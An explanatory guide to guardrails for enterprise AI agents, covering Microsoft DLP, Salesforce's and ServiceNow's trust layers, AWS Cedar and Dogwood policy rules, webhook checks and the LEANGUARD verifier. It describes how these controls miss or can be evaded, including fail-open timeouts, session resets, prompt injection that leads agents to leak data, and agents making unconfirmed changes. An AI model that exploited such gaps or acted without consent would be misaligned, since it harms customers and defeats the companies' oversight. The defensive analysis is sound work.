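When a policy includes an agent, DLP can block or record the agent's exchanges with people through Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and email. Microsoft lists the agent's exchanges with tools and other agents under auditing but not under DLP. In the lamp shop, DLP would cover an email the agent sends to a customer through the company's mail system, but not the values it passes to the payment system.

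DLP doesn't notify the agent when it blocks something. The agent might therefore close the lamp customer's ticket as answered although she never received the email. For this reason, Microsoft advises companies to send the alerts to the person responsible for the agent, who can work out how the block affected the rest of the task.

Announcements in autumn 2026 also covered local agents, which run on employees' own computers. Microsoft is extending DLP to them, and "Information security and compliance" advises companies to decide now which data must never leave through a local agent's prompts or tool calls. The same post warns that Microsoft is improving its built-in data types, which will change what existing rules match. Companies should retest their rules after the update, since an improved pattern can block content the old one allowed or miss content it caught.

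### Connector policies, which don't read the data

Microsoft has a second kind of policy that people often call DLP. These data policies are part of Power Platform, the family of tools that includes Copilot Studio. They govern connectors, which link an agent to services such as a customer database or a social network. An administrator sorts connectors into "business", "non-business" and "blocked". An agent can't use a blocked connector or combine a business connector with a non-business one.

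If the shop classes its customer database as business and a personal file-sharing service as non-business, no agent can use both. This stops an agent from moving any data between them, even data that matches no pattern. But the policy doesn't inspect the data sent through a permitted connector. If company email is also a business connector, the agent can send a customer's entire record to the wrong person without breaking the policy. Purview could catch that email if it recognised the data in it, so a company has reason to use Purview as well as the connector policy.

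### Why agents make recognition harder

DLP developed around people copying or sending files, which usually arrive unchanged, but an agent often rewrites the data. Suppose an agent reads a labelled personnel file and reports that one of the two warehouse managers is on long-term sick leave and will return in June. The report contains no identity number, and it shares so little wording with the original that a fingerprint would not match. It also has no label unless the software adds one.

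Translation can also weaken detection. A card number in a Polish email still passes the Luhn test, but an English keyword list may not match any supporting words near it, which lowers the confidence of the match. Exact matching is the most reliable method here, provided that the agent copies the values unchanged. But even exact matching can miss sensitive data when an agent combines details that are harmless separately. For example, a first name, a postcode and an order date from three different systems can together identify a customer.

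Passing labels on to new content helps with some of this. When Cowork writes a Word document from labelled sources, the document automatically inherits their highest-priority label, according to Microsoft. A harmless summary of a confidential file is then labelled confidential too, although the user can usually change the label. Content that agents create through Agent 365 does not inherit labels, so the summary of the personnel file would start without one, and a DLP rule that relies on labels would let it through.

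Agents also tend to handle more data than the task needs. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email an auditor the payment date from a transaction log. The tool that reads the file returns the full record, including sensitive financial details, and the agent may send the auditor more than the date. The paper calls this "data over-exposure". A DLP rule might recognise the account numbers but would have trouble determining whether the auditor should receive them. Auditors often should receive such details, but here only the user's request shows that the date was enough.

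A rule's effectiveness also depends on where it runs. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) points out that an agent with correct permissions can copy sensitive text into an internal query, its memory, a tool call or a log before any later step removes it. A check on the final email would leave those copies in place. Some vendors, including Salesforce, have tried to avoid this by masking the data before the model receives it.

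### How accurate are the detectors?

*PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a DLP check for prompts to coding agents. The check uses a language model, rather than patterns, to read a policy written in ordinary English and decide whether a prompt may go to the agent. On a fixed set of 927 prompts, it scored 96.5 per cent on the paper's main detection measure, EBR, and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of harmless prompts. The same policy scored between 86.4 and 96.5 per cent across four language models, so a company that changes the model behind such a check should test it again. Plain English also worked significantly better than the same policy in JSON, a structured data format.

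Even a false-positive rate of 3 per cent can make most blocks false, because most prompts at most companies are probably harmless. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 contain sensitive data. If the check stops all 10, it will also stop about 30 of the 990 harmless ones, so about three blocks in four will be false. Employees who see mostly false blocks may well look for ways around the check.

The test also covered an easier situation than a working agent faces. *PolicyGuard* leaves multi-turn conversations, deliberate evasion and production traffic to future work, and it checks prompts before they reach the model, not the tool calls that follow. Its results don't apply to Purview's patterns, which work differently.

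A company can measure how many of a rule's matches are false by running the rule in simulation mode and having people review the results. This doesn't show what the rule missed, because a simulation logs only matches. To estimate the misses, the company has to send invented records through each route the agent uses, including uploads, tool responses and summaries, and count how many the rule finds.

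## What does a vendor's built-in trust layer do to each request?

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records and answer support cases. In 2023 it added the Einstein Trust Layer, a chain of checks between that software and the language models it uses. Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, which uses the product's newer name, describes "a sequence of gateways and retrieval mechanisms". The layer combines a content filter, a form of data-loss prevention, and a contract that binds the model's supplier.

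Suppose the lamp shop runs its support desk on Salesforce. When an employee opens the support case about the cracked lamp, a feature called Service Replies drafts an answer for him to review. The steps below come from *Follow the Response Journey*, a Salesforce training unit for its customers.

1. The layer retrieves the records that the prompt needs. The prompt template has gaps for details such as the customer's name and order, and the layer fills them under the employee's own permissions. This step prevents harm, because a record that he can't open never enters the prompt.
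2. Grounding adds further facts, such as the refund policy from the shop's help articles. Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023) presents this as a way to get relevant answers with less invention. It blocks nothing.
3. Masking replaces names, card numbers and other personal details with placeholders. This prevents the outside model from receiving them, provided that the layer recognises them.
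4. Prompt defence adds instructions on how the model should behave. They make a bad answer less likely but, like any instruction to a model, they can fail.
5. The layer sends the prompt through an encrypted gateway to the model, which in Salesforce's example is OpenAI's. A "zero data retention" agreement forbids OpenAI to store the prompt or the response. This is a contractual promise.
6. A classifier scores the response for toxicity, meaning hateful, violent or otherwise offensive language. The layer records the score and passes it on.
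7. Demasking puts the real details back into the response.
8. The audit trail records the prompt, the original response, the toxicity scores and any feedback from the employee, all with times.

The employee then accepts, edits or ignores the draft. This decision matters because steps 6 to 8 may not stop a bad reply. Salesforce's developer page *Trust Layer* recommends that, for most uses, a person check each response before sharing it.

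### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI normally keeps prompts and responses for a while to look for abuse of its models. Under its agreement with Salesforce, it keeps neither, and Salesforce monitors for abuse instead.

The agreement limits what happens to the data after the model has processed it. OpenAI's servers still receive the customer's email, and the shop's logs can't show whether OpenAI deleted it. Companies often rely on contracts like this, but an auditor should list the agreement separately from the checks that run on each request.

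The audit trail also keeps the prompt and the response in storage on Salesforce's side, so the shop has to restrict who can read the trail.

### Masking, before and after

Salesforce uses two methods to find the details it masks. Pattern-based masking checks the form of the text, much as a DLP rule looks for card numbers, and also uses machine learning. Field-based masking, according to Salesforce, relies on the classification, sensitivity level, compliance category and encryption status that the customer has already recorded for each field in its database.

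In this invented example, the shop has marked the "contact note" field as sensitive:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The shop's record | Anna Berg, anna.berg@example.com, reports a cracked lamp. Contact note: deaf, do not telephone. |
| What the model receives | `<Person_0>`, `<Email_0>`, reports a cracked lamp. Contact note: `<Note_0>`. |
| What the model drafts | Dear `<Person_0>`, I'm sorry about your lamp. May we telephone you about a refund? |
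| What the employee sees | Dear Anna Berg, I'm sorry about your lamp. May we telephone you about a refund? |

Pattern-based masking can find the email address because it has a recognisable pattern. The contact note has no such pattern, so only the marking on its field protects it. If Anna typed her phone number into her message, only pattern-based masking could find it, because the number would not be in a marked field.

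The example also shows that masking can hide information the model needs. The model offered to telephone a deaf customer because the layer had masked the customer's deafness. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, the source of the `<Person_0>` style, describes two similar problems. In one, a user asks for help downloading the Amazon app, but the layer masks "Amazon" as a company name, so the model can't tell which app the user means. In the other, the layer mistakes a ten-digit sales order number for a US phone number and masks it.

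Masking has technical limits too. Salesforce warns developers that no detection model is fully accurate and that data from several countries can make patterns harder to detect. Turning masking on also limits every model to 65,536 tokens of context, even models that could otherwise take more.

### Does a high toxicity score block the response?

The toxicity scanner combines a rule-based profanity filter with a small classifier that Salesforce trained on more than 2.3 million texts. It scores each category, such as hate or violence, from 0 to 1 and also gives an overall score. It supports English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese, so Polish messages from the shop's customers are outside the languages it was tested on.

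Accounts differ on what happens after a high score. According to Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, a training unit for marketers, the layer blocks a hateful or profane reply before the customer receives it. In *Salesforce*, an article for the German technology site heise, Härtfelder likewise reports that the layer restores the masked details only after the response passes its checks.

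The developer documentation describes a weaker safeguard. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, the interface returns a flag and the scores with the generated text, and stores them in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. The document describes no automatic block and leaves "appropriate policy actions" to developers and customers. *Follow the Response Journey* is consistent with this. It says that the score goes to the application that requested the text, and that the layer then demasks the response and shows it to the employee.

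The developer page is better evidence than the marketing training unit because it specifies what the software returns. The training unit also claims that the layer masks personal data for agents, which Salesforce contradicts elsewhere. So the Trust Layer itself scores and logs, and blocking happens only if the application built on it acts on the score. Some Salesforce applications may well do so, including the marketing agents in the training unit. A company that needs blocking should test for it in the application it uses.

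A low toxicity score is only limited evidence that text is safe. Salesforce explains that a positive flag means high confidence that the text is toxic, but a negative flag means only that the model detected no toxicity.

### Why Salesforce switched masking off for its agents

In *LLM Data Masking*, Salesforce says it disabled masking for Agentforce, its product for building agents, "last year" because masking added latency and hindered the steps in which the agent plans and acts, and because many customers reported less accurate answers. Salesforce gives no measurement of the loss in accuracy.

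Its example is an agent that must look up one customer account and list similar ones. To judge similarity, the model needs the details that masking hides.

The lamp refund suggests why masking causes more trouble in a loop than in a single draft. The refund takes five model runs, so the layer would have to mask the growing context five times. It would also have to restore real values mid-task, because the customer database can't look up `<Email_0>`. If the shop's order numbers had ten digits, the layer might label Anna's order number as a phone number just when the model had to choose which order to refund.

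Salesforce's post is undated but was probably written in 2025, so the decision it places "last year" probably dates from 2024, the year Agentforce was launched. According to the post, Anthropic's Claude models will "soon" run inside Salesforce's own secure network. AI Platforms Atlas' *Salesforce AI*, a secondary source, dates the deal that brought this about to October 2025.

The decision appears to stand. Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking*, an undated training page, states that masking "is disabled for agents", and *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, also undated, describes it as "currently disabled". Masking remains available for Service Replies and other features outside Agentforce, including prompt templates that run in Salesforce's automated workflows. The layer therefore masks Anna's name when the shop's employee asks for a draft, but the model receives her name when an agent answers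 the same email.

Many descriptions of the product omit this. Härtfelder says the layer removes personal data when an agent processes a request. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as helping to prevent exposure of personal information in AI interactions. A buyer relying on such descriptions could easily assume that Agentforce masks customer data.

Salesforce cites its zero-retention agreements, limits on the data an agent may access, and customer-defined guardrails as alternatives to masking. The hosted Claude models offer more protection than an agreement because traffic stays inside Salesforce's network and never reaches an outside provider's servers. For a company mainly worried about the outside provider, that may be better than masking, which can miss a name.

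Unlike masking, none of these replacements hides data from the model. How much that matters depends on the harm. If an agent mistakenly puts one customer's address in an email to another, masking offers little help, because demasking would restore the real address before the email went out. Masking also offers little help against planted instructions that make an agent send records to an outsider, as in ForcedLeak, a flaw researchers found in Agentforce in 2025. Access limits do help, because an agent can't leak a record it can't retrieve.

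### ServiceNow's layer

ServiceNow sells software for handling requests to IT, personnel and customer-service departments. Its AI features are called Now Assist, and its built-in trust layer works differently in some ways.

The clearest difference is that ServiceNow applies its masking rules to AI agents as well as to its chatbot and other features, before any prompt goes to a model provider. As in Salesforce's layer, the model receives placeholders and the software restores the original text afterwards, according to ServiceNow's *Exploring Data Privacy for Now Assist*. However, the customer has to enable and configure masking.

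ServiceNow's *Data Privacy for Now Assist* describes two kinds of pattern. The first matches fixed forms, such as phone numbers. The second, named-entity recognition, uses a model to find items without a fixed form, such as names. It requires an additional licence, and ServiceNow limits how much data it can process.

ServiceNow's *User data usage policy for Now Assist* warns that masking may make answers less accurate because the prompt lacks the specific data. Salesforce switched masking off because of this problem, while ServiceNow lets customers decide whether to accept the trade-off. Masking does not change the data already stored in the customer's ServiceNow system.

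ServiceNow's documentation on harmful text is clearer than Salesforce's. *Now Assist Guardian* states that the guardrail logs offensive content by default and that an administrator can configure it to block. For agents, the administrator can choose "Log" or "Block and log" and change the setting at any time, according to *Enable Now Assist Guardian for AI agents*. Prompt injection protection is also enabled by default, but *Configure prompt injection attack protection* specifies that "enabled" means logging attempts. A company that keeps the default settings therefore has after-the-fact detection, even though the settings page shows the protection as active.

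ServiceNow warns in a training video that blocking responses adds latency, which gives administrators a reason to stay with logging. The severity setting works as it does in Microsoft's Foundry, where the low setting catches even mild language and the high setting catches only the worst.

| | Salesforce | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Masking for agents | Off | Available once the customer sets it up |
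| Offensive text | The layer scores and logs it, and the application decides what to do | The guardrail logs it by default and can block it |
| Outside model providers | Zero-retention agreements, or Claude inside Salesforce's network | Models run inside ServiceNow's network, with no access for the provider |

ServiceNow's guardrails differ in which features they cover. Prompt-injection detection applies to every generative AI feature, while offensiveness detection applies only to supported ones. The filter for sensitive topics applies only to chatbot conversations in companies that use ServiceNow's HR software. Even when all three are switched on, an administrator still has to check which apply to a given agent.

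### What the platform knows

A separate filter that receives Anna's contact note has to work out from the words whether it is sensitive. Salesforce's layer can use the marking that the shop put on the field years earlier, perhaps for a different purpose. It can also apply the employee's permissions before it builds the prompt, so it can keep out a confidential record without having to recognise it as confidential.

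Every call through Salesforce's own model interface passes through the trust layer, so developers don't have to remember to add the checks. After set-up, the layer also masks certain kinds of data by default in the features that support masking.

An agent that inherits all of its user's permissions can still do too much. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) reports a December addition that lets a company give an agent narrower rights than its user has. In Salesforce's example, an agent can read account details and draft an email but can't send it until a person has reviewed it. In the lamp shop, this limit would hold the email to Anna even if its wording looked harmless. The platform can enforce the limit more directly than anyone else because it sends the email.

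But permissions on retrieval don't control who reads the result. ServiceNow warns that an employee may have the right to summarise a case that some colleagues can't fully read. If the employee pastes the summary into the case's work notes, those colleagues can read it there, even though the layer applied the employee's permissions correctly.

### What happens outside the platform

The Trust Layer works on text going to and from a model. If the lamp shop's agent pays refunds through another company's payment system, that system has no information about which Salesforce fields the shop considers sensitive.

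In a larger change, Salesforce (2026) now offers its data and workflows to any agent through programming interfaces, command-line tools and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A salesperson can, for example, update sales records from within Claude. Salesforce can still refuse to release a record or make a change. But the outside agent's own harness assembles the prompt and calls the model, so steps such as masking and toxicity scoring would not normally apply to that call.

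In September 2026, Salesforce introduced an architecture for centrally controlling agents, models and data access. Companies can also use it with other vendors' technology. Newsbytes.PH's *Salesforce unveils AI control architecture for enterprise agents* (2026) describes six components, which customers can adopt together or separately. A company that adopts only some of them would have to work out which of its agents' actions those components cover.

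Agents that talk to a company's agents on a customer's behalf pose another problem. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation*, a post by Salesforce researchers (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), describes several failures that identity checks and single-message filters miss. A properly identified agent may politely ask for the phone number of a customer's co-signer, which the customer has no right to see. It may also widen a request gradually, so that each message looks harmless but the full sequence breaks the company's rules. Those rules also vary between companies, with one retailer allowing refunds of $500 without approval and another only $50.

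The researchers built a gateway, A2X Guard, that checks each incoming message against the whole conversation and the company's written policies, then passes it, holds it for a person or blocks it. They tested it on 391 conversations containing 1,608 violations. It caught 75 per cent of the violations, missing about 400, and wrongly flagged about 2.3 per cent of harmless messages. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model given the same rules, caught 79 per cent of the violations but wrongly flagged a third of the harmless messages.

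## How do policy layers decide whether a tool call may run?

A policy layer checks each tool call outside the model and allows or denies it before it takes effect. Some policy layers apply rules that the company has written. For example, if a retailer pays refunds of up to $500 without approval, an ordinary program can enforce that limit without a classifier by comparing the amount in the tool call with $500. Other policy layers send a description of the planned call to a separate service and use its response to allow or deny the call.

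Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a rule-based policy layer as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March 2026.

### A refund rule in Cedar

In AgentCore, a gateway intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and passes it to a policy engine, which applies the company's rules and returns allow or deny. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for checking calls at the gateway because the company can't trust the model's plan, so the model shouldn't enforce its own limits. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than instructions to the model, but they become hard to audit across many tools. The gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it, so any route around it needs a separate control.

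Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Each rule permits or forbids an action (the tool) by a principal (the user the agent acts for) on a resource (the gateway), and it can add conditions on the tool's input values.

In the example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a single rule permits the refund tool if the user is John and the amount is less than 500. Three calls show how the engine applies it:

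| Tool call | Does the rule match? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John's agent refunds $60 | Yes | Allow |
| Maria's agent refunds $60 | No, wrong user | Deny |
| John's agent refunds $500 | No, 500 is not less than 500 | Deny |

No rule forbids Maria's refund. The engine denies it because no rule permits it, and denial is the default.

A forbid rule blocks calls that another rule would permit. In another of AWS's examples, a forbid rule covers refunds requested more than 90 days after the order. If John's agent requests a $60 refund for a lamp ordered four months ago, the call matches both the permit and the forbid, and the engine denies it. One matching forbid overrides any number of permits, so a broad permit added later can't accidentally allow refunds on old orders. The same request always gets the same decision, regardless of the order of the rules.

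The gateway also applies the rules before any tool call, when the agent requests the list of tools. It leaves out tools that the rules would always deny, so the model never receives their descriptions.

### Where the values come from

John's name comes from his login token, which the model can't alter. The model supplies the amount in its tool call, along with the order date in the 90-day example. If the agent misreads the date, or copies a false one from a customer's letter, the engine checks the wrong date and allows the refund. The shop could avoid this by having the refund tool look up the date in the order database.

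A rule must also use the same units as the tool. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service uses the tools' descriptions to generate the list of inputs that a rule can test and their types, such as text, whole number or decimal. The type doesn't show whether a whole number is in euros or cents. If the lamp shop's payment system counts in cents, a €60 refund arrives as 6000, and a rule that requires an amount below 500 would deny every refund of €5 or more.

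### "$500 or less"

The third call in the table shows a mistake in AWS's documentation. As of April 2026, the documentation stated the requirement as "$500 or less", but its rule requires less than 500. The engine therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, even though it meets the stated requirement. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* correctly describes nearly the same rule as "less than $500".

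The error does the customer little harm here, since it only blocks a call that should be allowed. But it is also easy to write a rule that allows a call that should be blocked, and the engine will enforce that rule just as reliably.

Automated analysis catches some mistakes in Cedar rules. Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, software can translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and examine every possible request at once. In one AWS example, a rule permits refunds for customers who are both Gold and Platinum members. No customer can be both, so the rule never permits anything, and its author presumably meant "or". In another example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers while another forbids them under $500, so the first rule has no effect.

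The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In one case, adding a condition that seems to tighten the rule lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked.

None of this would catch the $500 mistake, since "less than 500" and "500 or less" are both sensible rules. Someone has to test a refund of exactly $500 or compare the rule with the written requirement. The company can also run the engine in a log-only mode, which AWS says records each decision without enforcing it, and look for refunds the engine would have wrongly denied.

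### Rules generated from ordinary English

Many companies already have their rules in a staff handbook, so AWS offers to translate them into Cedar. A language model drafts each rule, and software checks that every tool and input in it exists. Formal analysis then looks for rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The service sends any errors back to the model, which tries again.

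AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that these checks establish that a rule is well formed, but not that it expresses what its author meant. The service therefore returns each rule next to the sentence it came from so that a person can compare them. The post also advises authors to state exactly where a limit begins, since a ban on more than three refunds allows the third, while a ban on three or more denies it.

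Some sentences can't be translated into rules the policy engine can apply. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't mention a tool or a value. "Redact the number before storing the note" would require changing a call, and the engine can only allow or deny one. A ban on wire transfers at weekends fails because the policy language can't express days of the week. The service sets such sentences aside, and the company has to find another control for them or leave them to people.

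A rule can use a classifier when its condition concerns free text. In one example from the post, the engine denies a dispute filing if a classifier finds a US Social Security number in the description with a confidence of at least 0.2. The engine compares the score with 0.2 exactly, but the classifier's score can be wrong in all the ways a content filter's score can.

### Refunds that add up

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so no Cedar rule can keep a running total of refunds. A limit on that total would stop the lamp shop's agent from splitting a €250 refund in two.

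In summer 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents Dogwood's use in AgentCore. A rule can require an approval within the past hour, limit how many times a tool runs, or cap a total.

A cap on total spending can fail if the rule counts completed transfers instead of requested ones, a difference of one word. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the engine allows all three because none has finished. If it adds up requested transfers, the engine denies the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

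Counting requests also has a drawback, because the total includes requests that the engine denied. Suppose the shop caps the total at €200 and the agent mistakenly requests €250 for the lamp, which the engine denies. When the agent corrects the amount to €60, the requested total rises to €310, so the engine denies the correct refund too.

The history also covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the session's ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. If the shop's harness opens a session for each email, a customer who writes twice gets two separate limits. A rule can look back 24 hours at most, so it can't enforce a monthly cap. InfoQ reports that Amazon made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on a set of rules that uses history.

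Rules about approvals need as much care as rules about totals. One of AWS's sample rules denies refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge within the past 30 minutes. The rule matches the charge's number, so an approval for one charge can't be used to refund another. But it doesn't check whether the supervisor approved that amount, or limit the approval to one refund. Unless another rule or the payment system prevented it, the agent could refund more than the supervisor intended, or refund the same charge again, within those 30 minutes.

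### Asking an outside service

Microsoft's Copilot Studio can instead leave the decision to an outside security service. Before every tool call, it sends a web request (a webhook) to an address the company has registered and waits for the answer. This check covers only agents that let the model plan their steps, and Microsoft notes that older "classic" agents skip it.

The request contains the conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the tool's description, the proposed input values, and the IDs of the conversation and the step. The service must answer either "block" or "don't block", and may add a reason. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the service blocks the planned email because its blind-copy field contains an unexpected address.

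A Cedar rule could catch the same email by checking a list of permitted addresses, but someone would have to write that list first. The outside service can also check things that no one listed in advance, such as whether anything in the conversation explains the extra recipient. However, a company that uses the service loses the guarantee that the same call always gets the same verdict, and it sends customers' messages to another system. Microsoft doesn't let companies choose which of this data to share, and warns that a provider may store it in another region.

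Microsoft's documents differ slightly on what happens when the service misses its one-second limit. The September 2025 announcement said that the agent continues as if the service had approved, and the instructions for developers of security services still said so in June 2026. But the administrators' guide describes a setting for services that answer late or return an error. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and an administrator can change it to "Block the query".

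The webhook fails open by default. The administrators' guide is slightly unclear on this point, because it says a call proceeds if there is no response within one second but doesn't mention the setting that blocks the call instead. A company that chooses to block should therefore connect a deliberately slow test service and confirm that the tool call stops.

If the lamp shop handles 1,000 refunds a day with four tool calls each, and only one answer in 200 comes late, the default lets 20 tool calls a day run unchecked.

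Microsoft's own service for answering the webhook is Defender, its security software. Microsoft (2026) explains that Defender evaluates the intent and destination of each planned action, because a manipulated agent may do harm without exceeding its permissions. In one scenario, hidden instructions in a shared document lead an agent to read a sensitive file and try to email it outside the company. The agent has permission to read the file and to send email, but Defender blocks the email because the combination looks malicious. In another, someone questions a public support chatbot to find out what it can do, and Defender blocks the tool calls those questions trigger.

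These scenarios show what Defender is meant to do. Microsoft's post gives no rates of misses or false blocks, so a buyer would have to measure them.

When Defender blocks a call, it also alerts the security team, but the alerts depend on a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Without that connection, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but the alerts don't appear in its portal, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. Staff could then assume there were no attacks when Defender had blocked several.

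### LEANGUARD and other formal policies

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier policy layers with more expressive rules and stronger guarantees. Progent restricts each agent to the tool calls it needs, using symbolic conditions on the calls. AgentSpec is a small language for stating what triggers a rule, what the rule tests and what the software should then do. FORGE uses policies written in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones, and enforces them through a monitor that every action must pass. The monitor's guarantee depends on stated assumptions about what it can observe.

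LEANGUARD, published in November 2026, uses Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It intercepts each tool call and reads the facts it needs from the company's database, which for a shop would include who owns the order and whether it has arrived. It doesn't treat claims in the model's tool call as evidence, so a false order date in a customer's letter would not affect a rule that uses the date on record.

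LEANGUARD allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one permit covers the call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No forbid applies.
- Every check ran without an error.

The last condition matters most for rules that contain a "not". Suppose the shop allows a refund only if the order has not already been refunded, and the refund record is missing. A program that treats a missing record as proof of no earlier refund would allow the payment, but LEANGUARD denies it.

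LEANGUARD's rules can depend on earlier events, for instance by requiring the agent to read an order's status before changing it. LEANGUARD records each allowed call before the tool runs, so simultaneous calls can't exceed a limit. When a rule requires the customer's consent, each confirmation covers one action with its exact values and works only once, which closes the gap in Amazon's sample approval rule.

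### What the proof covers

The researchers defined what a policy means in two ways, as the program that computes the verdict and as a definition in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about the order of events. They then proved that the two agree on every policy and every possible history, including cases where a check ends in an error. Lean checks the proofs once, when the company builds the policy, so tool calls don't wait for a proof.

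This rules out bugs in which the rule is right but the program applies it wrongly. If LEANGUARD allows a call, the call satisfies the written policy.

The guarantee holds only if the software that reads the database reports its contents accurately, every call that matters passes through LEANGUARD, and the written policy matches what the company meant. For the experiments, a language model drafted the policies and people corrected them by hand. The proof would still hold if someone wrote "less than 500" in a policy when the company meant "500 or less".

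### Testing LEANGUARD

The main test used 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. The researchers turned the enforceable parts of the three policies into 45 rules for 43 tools. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once without a guard, once with LEANGUARD refusing calls without explanation, and once with LEANGUARD explaining which rule a refused call had broken and suggesting what to do.

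Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't check customers' consent afterwards. With LEANGUARD, no forbidden call ran, but its design guarantees this for any set of rules.

LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls in the two guarded versions of the test. These included 338 changes the customer hadn't confirmed and 268 calls concerning something the customer didn't own. Another 534 were mostly attempts by telecom agents to use tools on the customer's phone, which the agents weren't meant to call. Many of the stopped calls would probably have done no harm. In the unguarded runs, none of the 312 calls of this last kind changed anything.

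Some of LEANGUARD's stops were false blocks. It stopped 164 calls only because two of its rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and another 72 because the connecting software mishandled prices. Together these were about 14 per cent of all stops.

The effect on the agents' work varied by industry:

| Tasks completed | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
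| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Sankar and colleagues conclude that task success does not change significantly when LEANGUARD explains its refusals. That holds for the overall drop of 1.8 points (p = 0.21), though refusals without explanations did cause a significant loss (p = 0.007). For a retailer, the retail result in the first row is more relevant. Retail success fell by about eight points even with explanations, and when the researchers repeated the official test tasks four times with one of the models, it fell from 86.9 to 75.0 per cent. The overall drop was smaller because the other two industries improved slightly. A retail rule that allows only one modification per order may have contributed to the retail drop, since it is stricter than the benchmark's policy.

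Explanations helped the agents recover from refusals, but recovery remained uncommon. The agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1 per cent of the refused actions when given an explanation, compared with 5.5 per cent when given none.

The researchers also had Lean search for a corrected call and prove that the policy would allow it. This worked for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong input value, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the tests, so no agent received a correction, and the effect of corrections on task success is unknown.

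Agents executed a rule-breaking call in 2.6 per cent of runs under Progent and 2.0 per cent with no guard, a difference that may well be chance. These figures count violations of LEANGUARD's rules, so LEANGUARD scores zero by construction, and they are weak evidence of how Progent would perform with well-written rules of its own.

With LEANGUARD and its explanations in place, a language model judging the runs against the benchmark's whole policy still flagged 6.5 per cent of them, down from 9.7 per cent without a guard. Some of these judgments were wrong. Others concerned requirements nobody had turned into rules, such as when to pass a customer to a human. In a few cases the record of the customer's consent was wrong, for example because it omitted a payment limit the customer had set. A separate model had produced those records from the conversation, and the proof does not cover that step.

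### Blocking attacks by blocking almost everything

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. LEANGUARD reduced the success of attacks in the user's own message from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and of indirect prompt injection from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. But the agents had permission only to read data, so they couldn't book trips or place trades, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

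Telecom is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, while the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. The test doesn't show how well LEANGUARD would do in a business like the lamp shop, where the agent has to be allowed to pay refunds and an attacker wants one.

In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LEANGUARD, the agent made no changes through a tool. The harm was in what it told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A policy layer on tool calls doesn't check the final output, so it didn't stop these answers.

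### Permitted refunds for bad reasons

Suppose a customer emails the shop and attaches a letter saying that his €60 lamp cost €190. The agent uses this price and requests a €190 refund. A rule that only checks the amount against the shop's €200 limit would allow the refund. LEANGUARD's rules could instead compare the amount with the order record and deny it.

Now suppose the customer states the right price but lies about the lamp being cracked. The order is his, it arrived last week, and he paid €60. Every value in the tool call is correct, and no database records whether the lamp is cracked. An outside service could check the conversation for signs of fraud, but in one second it would have little to go on besides the customer's false claim. The shop could ask for a photograph or hold such refunds for a person to review.

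The manager who types "refund everyone who complained about the lamps" causes a similar problem without any deception. She has the authority to order refunds, and each one goes to a real customer for the right amount. Nothing in an individual call shows whether that customer's lamp was cracked. A €1,000 cap on the total would stop the refunds after sixteen payments of €60, but it would then block refunds for cracked lamps as well as mistaken ones.

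## Which of an agent's actions does a guardrail see?

Even a correct Cedar rule does nothing about a refund that bypasses its gateway, so companies need to measure placement coverage before accuracy.

Ideally, every route to an effect passes through a check, which security engineers call "complete mediation". *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, makes this a formal requirement. A route that skips the check violates the requirement even if the policy would have allowed the action. *Metis* (2026) argues that a control should also report which routes it covers, because calls to two tools with the same effect may pass through different checks.

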